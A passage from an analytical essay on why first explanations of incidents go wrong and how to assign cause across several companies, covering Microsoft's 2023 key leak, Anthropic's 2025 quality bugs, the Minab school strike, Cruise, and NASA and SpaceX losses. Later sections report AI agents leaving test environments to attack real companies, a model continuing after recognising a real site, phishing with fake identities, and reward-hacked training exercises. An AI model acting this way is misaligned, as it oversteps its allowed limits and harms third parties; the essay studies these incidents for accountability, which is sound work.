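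The Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed the intrusion, later found that this was only a theory. Microsoft had established only that such a leak was technically feasible, according to the board's report as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. In a passage quoted by TechTarget, the board added that Microsoft had no logs or other evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump.

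"Most probable" was a poor choice of words. It can mean that a theory is the best one anybody has thought of, but most readers will take it to mean that the theory is likely to be true. Microsoft could have said it was examining a possible leak through a crash dump and had not found the dump.

Microsoft took about six months to correct its September 2023 post. It acknowledged to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not update it until 12 March 2024. By then the board was finishing its review and had repeatedly asked when Microsoft would issue a correction. The board's questions seem to have helped bring about the correction.

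The harm is hard to measure because nobody has established how the key leaked. A crash-dump leak needs a fairly narrow repair, such as removing keys from memory copies before engineers can open them. If the attackers used another route, that repair would not have closed it. For six months, customers deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud had an explanation that the company could not support. The board cited the late correction among its reasons for finding Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", according to the summary quoted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024).

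### Bugs that looked like a policy

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Some accused the company of weakening the models on purpose to save money, which Anthropic denied (Willison, 2025). The users were right about the decline, but they could not tell what caused it. Irregular bad answers could come from a company cutting quality at busy times or from a fault affecting only some requests.

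Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) blames three bugs that overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August in how the company spread traffic raised the figure, which peaked at 16% two days later.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
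- Also in late August, a change to the code that chooses each next token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Sometimes the most likely token dropped out of consideration altogether.

The first bug helps explain why users disagreed so much. A conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so one person could get a long run of bad answers while another had no trouble. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

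The third bug followed a premature diagnosis that led engineers to remove a working safeguard. In December 2024, they had added a workaround for a problem that occasionally dropped the most likely token. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But a deeper fault remained in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, and the workaround had been hiding it.

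Anthropic was slow to find the bugs partly because its standard tests missed them. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test score may barely change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

The company's early updates were also incomplete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), published on 9 September, described two resolved bugs and said that the one affecting Sonnet 4 since 5 August had reached a "small percentage" of requests. The full account a week later described three bugs and reported the 16% peak. The corrected routing did not reach every platform until 18 September. The 9 September update said that the company was still investigating, which made it easier to add findings later.

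The same update denied any intentional degradation. Anthropic could reasonably say this early, because it could know its own policy before finding every bug. Outsiders could not check the claim, and the postmortem is also the company's own account. But the postmortem is much more useful than the denial, because it gives dates, affected models and rates that customers can compare with their own records. Willison, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered.

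Anthropic's customers made similar complaints in the spring of 2026, and this time one cause was a deliberate change. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that on 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits, and told users about the change inside the product. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it called the wrong trade-off. The other causes were a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning and an instruction to write shorter answers.

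The post repeats that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true, since the model itself had not changed, but customers had complained about the answers, and the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse ones in exchange for speed. Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anyone who assumed the 2026 decline was another set of accidental bugs would have been partly wrong.

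### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children.

President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had hit the school, while critics of military AI suspected the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that used Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes AI as the "prime suspect" in the days after the strike.

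The claim about Iran was soon contradicted. On 11 March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated data that still labelled the school as a military target. The building had once been part of the naval base next to it, but by 2016 a fence separated the two.

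The officials who described the inquiry thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but said it was too soon to rule it out because investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked the data. A week later, Albergotti blamed humans instead of AI and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school. But on the same day, the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), another automatically written entry, stated that an AI system had caused the error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* called the system only "reportedly implicated".

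In September, Bloomberg published an account citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Torpey's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, the officials described bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and overreliance on Maven. The old record went into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the system to flag stale records, though it is unclear why.

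If that account is right, Maven may have worked as designed and still contributed, because people check less when they believe a program is checking for them. Neither "AI did it" nor "humans did it" would describe that cause well. Uber's test driver in Tempe had trusted her car's software in a similar way. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if both statements are true, Maven could still have made people work less carefully.

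The officials and other reports describe several more contributing factors. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checks. Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, says that staff ignored repeated alerts from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Public accounts do not make clear how those alerts relate to the warnings that users expected from Maven.

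All this remains provisional. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April but Central Command kept it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November. Nearly everything the public knows about Maven's role therefore comes from unnamed officials, whose account deserves less confidence than an NTSB report with a public docket.

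In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It based this finding on the failure to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it could assess that failure without first deciding how much Maven had contributed.

Blaming AI could distract people from the decisions of commanders and analysts, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) complained eight days after the strike. Clearing AI too early could have stopped officials from asking what staff expected Maven to check. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. That fix makes sense only if someone has examined how the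 people and the software worked together.

### Why people settle on the first explanation

Anchoring, in which an early piece of information pulls later judgements towards it, is one of several habits of thought that could produce errors like these. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65.

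A study of emergency doctors is more relevant to accident investigation than one about guessing percentages. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined records of 108,019 patients with known heart failure who came to US veterans' hospitals short of breath. Both heart failure and a blood clot in the lung can cause this symptom. For about 4% of the patients, the reason for the visit recorded before they saw a doctor mentioned heart failure.

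Doctors tested 13.2% of all the patients for a clot. When the note mentioned heart failure, the testing rate was 4.6 percentage points lower after adjustment for other differences, and the tests done came about 15 minutes later. Yet over the next 30 days, clots were about equally common with and without the mention, which suggests that the doctors were responding to the wording. The researchers did not assign the notes at random, though, so the groups may have differed in ways the records did not show.

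The title of an incident ticket can affect where an engineer looks for the cause. An engineer who opens a ticket titled "agent deleted customer orders" will probably read the agent's transcript first. If the title is "customer orders missing since 2 a.m.", the engineer has more reason to check employee accounts and the backup system as well.

Another habit, hindsight bias, makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a flood precaution. About three quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants learned that the city had taken no precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent.

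Before the Minab strike, the analyst's 2019 note was one remark among a vast number of records, and the people choosing targets never saw it. The note looks like an unmistakable warning in hindsight, so investigators should ask what each person could see at the time. This does not excuse everything. If the reports of alerts to recheck old intelligence are correct, those alerts would have been clear warnings when they appeared.

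Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested for this bias by giving 112 anaesthetists 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed. They also wrote a second version of each case, with identical care but a permanent injury instead of a temporary one, or the reverse. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

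That result should worry AI incident reviewers, because the size of the harm often depends on luck, such as whether a backup works. One remedy is to show some reviewers the transcript only up to the agent's action and ask them to judge that action before they learn what happened next.

A withdrawn explanation can also keep influencing people who know it was withdrawn. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, even though they could recall the correction. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of arson, which gave them another cause.

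Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most, but not quite all, of the influence of false information. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, or when the correction came late.

Microsoft's correction had most of these disadvantages. The original claim came from the company that ran the systems, the correction took six months, and Microsoft had no other explanation. The NTSB could more easily replace the story of the driverless Tesla because it could explain the empty seat. When investigators withdraw a cause and have no replacement, they can at least say which findings still stand and which repairs people should no longer rely on.

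### What Cruise left out

None of these habits explains why someone would leave out an important fact they know. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

In its early public account, Cruise described the human driver who had fled and the robotaxi's hard braking, but omitted that the robotaxi had then moved again and dragged the pedestrian, making her injuries worse. What Cruise did say was broadly true, but a reader would have concluded that somebody else had caused the collision and that the robotaxi had responded as well as it could.

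The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to show the full video rather than describe the dragging, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody told the regulators what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators. It did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators.

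In November 2024, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report, which Cruise had sent to the federal road safety agency the day after the crash, also left out the dragging.

The omission did much of the damage to Cruise, which Albergotti uses as an example of how one accident can turn people against a technology. California cited misrepresentation of safety information as one reason for suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, although its cost and growing competition also influenced that decision.

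Whether a wrong explanation was an honest error or a self-serving selection of facts depends on what the speaker knew at the time. The Texas police seem to have believed their explanation and had nothing to gain from it. Tesla had much to gain from blaming a human driver, but it pointed to physical evidence that others could examine. Cruise knew about the dragging and left it out of its account.

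Microsoft's September post may have been an honest overstatement, but by November the company knew the post was wrong and left it online for another four months. Outsiders often cannot tell what a company knew on a given date, so investigators have good reason to preserve drafts and internal messages along with the technical logs.

### How often are first explanations wrong?

There does not seem to be a published rate of wrong early explanations for AI incidents. Counting famous corrections would not supply one. The count would miss many first explanations that were right, because they attract little attention, and it would also miss wrong ones that nobody investigated further. Microsoft's crash-dump theory might still be the accepted account if a review board had not asked questions.

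The nearest figures on how often early explanations were wrong are the transfer rates described earlier for Microsoft's generative-AI services, where roughly one incident in ten moved from one engineering team to another. In those cases, the first judgement about where the problem lay was apparently wrong or incomplete. But the right team can still explain an incident wrongly, and a team may transfer an incident for other reasons. The figures also cover routine faults at one company up to early 2024, so they are weak evidence about a major intrusion or a missile strike.

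With little effort, a company could measure how often its first explanations are wrong. For every incident above a chosen severity, it would record the first stated cause, the date and the level of confidence. Someone who had not written that explanation would later compare it with the final finding. The company would need to include incidents where the two matched, and separately count those whose cause nobody established.

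## How should causes be assigned when several companies were involved?

In many AI incidents, other companies hold part of the evidence a company needs to check its first explanation. At least five organisations were connected to the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that OpenAI's agents had exploited a package service made by JFrog, then set up a base in code that a Modal Labs customer was running on that company's cloud platform.

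Reuters first reported that the agents had got into Modal's own systems, and Hugging Face then edited its reconstruction to make clear that they had not. A Modal customer had left an entry point open to the internet without any security. If the flaw had been in Modal's platform, it could have exposed all of Modal's customers, but this customer could fix its own mistake.

The table lists what each kind of company may contribute to an incident and what evidence it may hold. The contractor example comes from a separate set of incidents during hacking tests that the security company Irregular ran for AI developers.

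| Party | Possible part in the cause | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Training, prompts, switching off safeguards | The model, its transcripts, training records |
| Tool supplier (JFrog) | A flaw in its software | Source code, reports from other customers |
| Evaluation contractor (Irregular) | A badly isolated test environment | Configuration history, network logs, other clients' results |
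| Host (Modal) | Weak separation between customers (not found here) | Traffic and account records |
| Deploying company (Modal's customer) | An unsecured entry point | Its own code and access logs |
| Operator (the staff running the agents) | Letting a suspicious run continue | Messages, alerts, notes of who decided what |
| Target (Hugging Face) | Weaknesses that the intruder used | Server logs, stolen credentials |

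One company can have several of these roles, as OpenAI did when it both developed and operated the agents.

When many people help to produce an outcome, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the "problem of many hands". Each person can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others. When several companies are involved in an AI incident, investigators have the further problem that each company controls some of the records.

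### Why the shared record stays incomplete

Contracts can limit what outsiders publish. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the review covered a risk report, not an incident. But under similar terms, a client could stop an incident investigator from publishing the client's mistake.

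Companies that depend on their clients also have commercial reasons to wait. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026) that it had held back its account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. It published last, although it was the only company that could see every client's results from its environment. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

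Fear of liability adds to this silence. None of the four companies answered The Record's questions about possible legal action or contact from law enforcement. Employees may have their own reasons to keep quiet. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

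When several companies are involved, they are tempted to blame whoever is absent or least able to reply. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The test driver in Uber's Tempe crash is a plausible example. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

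A small supplier can end up in a similar position among companies. It would help to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, as Irregular recommends. The agreement should also let a contractor warn its other clients without anyone's approval. In this case, Irregular warned OpenAI fairly quickly, on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified it.

### Two lost spacecraft

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars. Lockheed Martin, the contractor that built the spacecraft, supplied figures for the effect of the thruster firings in pound-force seconds. The navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory treated these figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor, and the spacecraft came in much too low.

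Within a week of the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, an internal review had found the mismatch between measurement units. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999) attributes the loss to a failure to recognise and correct the error when information passed between the two teams. In a statement carried by SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a NASA official said the problem "was not the error" but the failure of NASA's own checks to detect it. Tom Gavin, a senior JPL manager quoted in *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, said nobody was blaming Lockheed Martin, the contractor that had made the mistake. NASA's explanation is more credible because it would have been in the agency's interest to blame only the contractor.

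According to the release carried by SpaceNews, an investigation board's 10 November report named the failed conversion of units as the root cause and listed eight contributing factors, including poor communication and the lack of a complete test of the navigation software. The missing test is a better candidate for a root cause, because correcting the units would have prevented only this error, while a full test might have caught others too.

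The board worked quickly because NASA was due to land another spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, on 3 December. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) focuses mostly on recommendations for that landing and leaves further work to a second phase. NASA still lost the lander, probably because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as touchdown. The report had addressed known weaknesses, but this flaw was unrelated to them.

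SpaceX's first explanation of its own accident put more of the cause on a supplier. On 28 June 2015 its Falcon 9 rocket broke up 139 seconds into CRS-7, an uncrewed supply flight to the International Space Station. About three weeks later Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told reporters that a strut holding a helium tank had probably failed. He said the strut's material was certified for 10,000 pounds of force but had failed at 2,000 (quoted in Spaceflight Now, *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX’s 2015 launch failure*, 2018). SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* calls the company's conclusions preliminary and promises more checks on whether parts perform as certified.

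NASA's independent review team agreed that a steel fitting at the end of the strut could well have broken. But *Design error may have caused SpaceX rocket explosion in 2015* (Miller, 2018) quotes the team criticising SpaceX for choosing an industrial-grade casting instead of an aerospace-grade one for this critical part, which was exposed to extreme cold. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) adds that SpaceX had disregarded the manufacturer's recommended safety margin of four to one. The team therefore thought a design error was more likely than a manufacturing defect to have started the failure (*NASA Investigation Linked 2015 Falcon 9 Failure to Design Error*).

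Either account could explain the broken strut, but they require different fixes. If the supplier delivered bad parts, SpaceX should test every part or find another supplier. If SpaceX chose an unsuitable part, it has to change how it selects and tests parts, including those from other suppliers. NASA found that SpaceX had resolved all the identified issues by its next NASA launch, in January 2016, so the disagreement does not seem to have delayed the fixes.

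The public waited much longer for NASA's view. Government Executive (2018) reports that the agency completed its inquiry in December 2015 but released the summary more than two years later. A SpaceX spokesperson replied that NASA "came to the same conclusion as SpaceX" that the company had dealt with all credible causes before flying again. The two sides agreed on the repairs but still differed over why the part had failed.

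### Claude in Irregular's test environment

Anthropic's case raises the same question about a contractor's mistake and a client's checks. In the exercises, Claude models had to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of text, but an open internet connection let them reach real companies instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Irregular's August post and OpenAI's statement (2026) about its own models in the same environment describe three parts of the cause differently.

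| | Anthropic | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open connection | July: a misunderstanding between the two companies, unnoticed by both. Late August: a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment | Internet access was "unintentionally made available" | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
| The instructions | Told Claude it had no internet access, but set no limits on where to search | Named the target and its internal addresses; gave no instruction to attack the real site | Told the models they had no internet access |
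| The models' conduct | July: an arguably reasonable mistake. September: biased reasoning and recklessness | Shows nothing "particularly notable" about any model | A model mistook a real website for part of the simulation |

Whether the open internet connection is called a "misunderstanding" or a "misconfiguration" affects who was responsible for it. If the companies had never agreed whether the exercise needed internet access, both were responsible for settling that. If Irregular had promised a closed environment and delivered an open one, the error was mainly Irregular's. Fortune (2026) called it a misconfiguration by Irregular the day after Anthropic's report, although Anthropic had described a shared misunderstanding.

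The agreed specification and the environment's change history could settle the matter, but none of the companies has published either. The public evidence suggests that the error came from Irregular, because OpenAI also told its models that they had no internet access. Two clients are more likely to have relied on the same wrong description than to have misunderstood Irregular independently. But Anthropic also had chances to catch the error, and acknowledged that both companies could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the runs live or read the transcripts more thoroughly.

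The companies also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traced it to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reported that its three July incidents each came from a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, switching off one scenario would not have been enough. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward objecting that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one.

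Woodward also found three explanations in Irregular's post for why a fictional company shared its name with a real website: the staff had overlooked the site, the site was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test is written. Checking the names repeatedly, one of Irregular's remedies, would be most useful if the domain appeared later. The first two explanations can both be true, since people easily overlook obscure sites, but the post doesn't establish whether the domain existed when Irregular chose the name. The Record's criticism was wrong on one point, since Irregular's post states that the company made sure affected parties were notified.

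In its instructions, Anthropic had told Claude something false about its surroundings, which gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is still a clear prohibition even if somebody leaves a connection open.

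In several runs, Claude also could not reach its simulated target and went looking for another. Investigators could easily miss this if they focus on the open connection, and Irregular's post does not mention it. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution. Impossible tasks played a similar part in the Hugging Face attack.

Irregular argued that the incident showed nothing notable because the real site was poorly secured and most leading models could have broken into it. That argument is about the models' skill, not about why Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that a site was real.

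Irregular also reported that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. This rarity suggests that the open connection did not determine the outcome by itself. It does not show that the models nearly always behaved well, because most runs may have had a working target, leaving the model no reason to look elsewhere. Irregular and its clients could probably work together to calculate a more useful figure, which is how often models left the exercise when the connection was open and the target was out of reach.

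In a separate, roughly comparable incident, AISI had connected its tests to the internet on purpose and named several systems as out of scope. Claude Mythos 5 still created fake online identities and sent phishing emails to real software developers. This kind of conduct can therefore occur without an accidental connection or a false statement about the internet. However, AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, which it considers a possible contributing cause. It also remained unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

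Anthropic's July explanation was also favourable to its newest model. The company was cautiously optimistic because an internal research model had stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran that incident for its September assessment, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The company had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its first search overlooked some transcripts.

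The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported the September assessment but repeated the old explanation that the environment had misled the model and the model had believed it, even though Anthropic had just said it was no longer confident that the model had believed it.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for fixes because the companies don't have to agree on fault before each looks for what it could have done. It works less well as a finding of cause, since Irregular also had fixes to make.

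### A score for each contribution

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure how much an outcome depended on each factor. A factor is decisive if changing it would change the outcome. If *k* is the smallest number of other facts that investigators would have to change to make a factor decisive, its degree of responsibility is 1/(*k*+1). A factor that can't be made decisive this way scores 0.

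Suppose an agent attacked a real company only because a connection was open, its simulated target was unreachable and it was willing to go outside the exercise. Removing any one of these factors would have prevented the attack, so *k* = 0 for each factor and each scores 1/(0+1) = 1.

Suppose the contractor and the developer had each left a different connection open, and either was enough for the attack. Closing the contractor's connection would have stopped the attack only if the developer's had also been closed. That is one other change, so *k* = 1 and each open connection scores 1/(1+1) = 1/2.

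| Situation | *k* | Score for each factor |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures, all necessary | 0 | 1 |
| Two open connections, either sufficient | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ten open connections, any one sufficient | 9 | 1/10 |
| One open connection and two skipped checks, either of which would have closed it | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, a check by either company would have prevented the attack, so by this measure neither can defend itself by saying that the other should have checked.

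The scores help with planning repairs. A score of 1 means that correcting this factor alone would have prevented the incident, while a score of 1/2 means that at least one other repair would also have been needed. Engineers can estimate *k* by rerunning an incident with different combinations of conditions changed, but because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs, they will get probabilities instead of the yes-or-no answers above.

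The scores are unsuitable for dividing legal fault or damages. If three failures were each necessary, each scores 1, so the total is 3 rather than 100%. If ten companies each independently left a connection open, each scores only a tenth, though none was less careless because the others were careless too. The scores also do not account for what anyone knew or had a duty to do. PyPI, where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, was necessary for that attack, so it would score 1 even though it was operating normally.

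Courts ask whether a company owed somebody a duty, whether it could have foreseen the harm and what precautions were reasonable. A contract may then decide which company pays. Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which averages a factor's responsibility over the situations that a person thought possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one with a live bullet, and nobody knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame is still not a legal judgement, because it does not consider whether a person should have known more.

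The law can also decide who pays without dividing fault. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying the American rule for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, which makes the company carrying out the activity pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Victims would still have to show whose agent harmed them, but not which precaution failed. Investigators could then study the failed precautions with less at stake, though companies would have more reason to dispute whose agent caused the harm.

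### The dispute over "rogue agents"

Investigators can also blame a model for decisions that people made. In a longer report on the Hugging Face attack, published by Princeton University, Nguyen and colleagues argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" hide management's decisions. OpenAI's managers set the goals and limits, loosened rules for certain tests and resumed the tests after a compromise. Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting problems "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which companies can be held accountable. They argue that an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour risks helping the company defend itself.

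Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly argues that crediting models with autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

Nguyen and colleagues are right about fault. A model cannot pay damages or resign, and a company that chose to run it without safeguards should not escape liability because the model did something unexpected. The chronology also supports their emphasis on managers, who received warnings and could have responded by halting earlier. But they go too far in saying the tests "allowed" agents onto the open web. OpenAI had meant to block that access, and the agents got around the barrier by exploiting a flaw in the package service. Investigators need to know that difference to decide what to repair.

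Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, argues that playing down the misalignment misses the point, though it acknowledges that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and may have built its test badly. OpenAI moved toward this view when it revised its explanation in September. The company has an interest in blaming misalignment, as its critics say, but doing so also required it to search more widely for harm.

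The best argument for studying models' motives is that they can often be traced back to management. Anthropic's inquiry into Claude's reasoning led the company to examine its training exercises. In April 2026, months before it found the incidents, Anthropic had paused changes to those exercises and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use.

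Anthropic then trained a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the model it started from and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment does not prove that bad exercises caused the July incidents, and Anthropic calls the link a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, "the model was reckless" and "managers let the company produce exercises faster than it could check them" describe the same cause at different levels.

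Investigators can therefore study a model's conduct without holding the model responsible. They should trace each finding about the model to the people who trained it, tested it and decided what it could access. An inquiry limited to management might get the network fixed but leave the same tendency in a model that thousands of other companies use.

### Parallel inquiries

Several public authorities are now examining the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen and colleagues list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, who are conducting separate inquiries. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that House members also sent two letters, with 51 signatures between them, asking how the agents had escaped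 and who was watching.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures or oversight. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the apparent infiltration of banks by AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). She did not name the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

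The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some cases, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. The Commission could in principle repeat an incident with one condition changed, which would be hard for a court relying on documents and witnesses. But these powers are aimed at model developers, so the Commission would have less direct access to a contractor's network records. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a test that was meant to be closed but reached real companies.

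Legal inquiries can subpoena evidence that companies and their contractors could withhold from voluntary ones. Internal messages, for example, could show whether Anthropic and Irregular agreed on a closed environment, or why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue. Investigators in separate inquiries can also check one another's conclusions if they obtain the same records.

Legal investigations may also make the cause harder to find. Each authority looks for violations of the law it enforces, such as whether a company misled consumers or whether someone committed a crime, so its findings may leave out a supplier or a design flaw that broke no law. Employees facing a criminal investigation have good reason to say nothing, and a settlement can end a case before anybody publishes the evidence. Companies may also write vaguer public accounts because opponents can quote an early admission in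 court.

The NTSB avoids part of this problem because courts cannot use its finding of probable cause in a damages suit, and its party system gives companies a role in establishing the facts. AI companies have no comparable protection when they publish a postmortem. Authorities could still agree to collect one shared set of logs, transcripts and configuration records, let every company mark the facts it disputes, and argue about fault separately. Engineers would not have to answer the same questions in seven offices, and a company would find it harder to give each office a different story.

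## How sure must investigators be before they act or name a cause?

The furniture maker's two teams still disagree about the fraudulent invoice, but the company can suspend its agent without settling the argument. If the suspension proves unnecessary, the company loses a few days' work and switches the agent back on. A lasting repair needs better evidence, because the wrong repair wastes money and leaves the danger in place. Publicly blaming the AI developer needs the most evidence, because a wrong accusation can go on influencing people after the company withdraws it, and delaying a correct one by a month usually does little harm.

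The minimum certainty for each decision depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that acting on an explanation gains *G* if the explanation is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that it is right, acting pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranged, that gives:

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If a wrong accusation would do 19 times as much harm as delaying a right one, the company should be at least 95% (19/20) sure before accusing anyone. Nobody can measure such harms exactly, but rough figures are enough to show how far apart the thresholds are.

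### Suspending the agent

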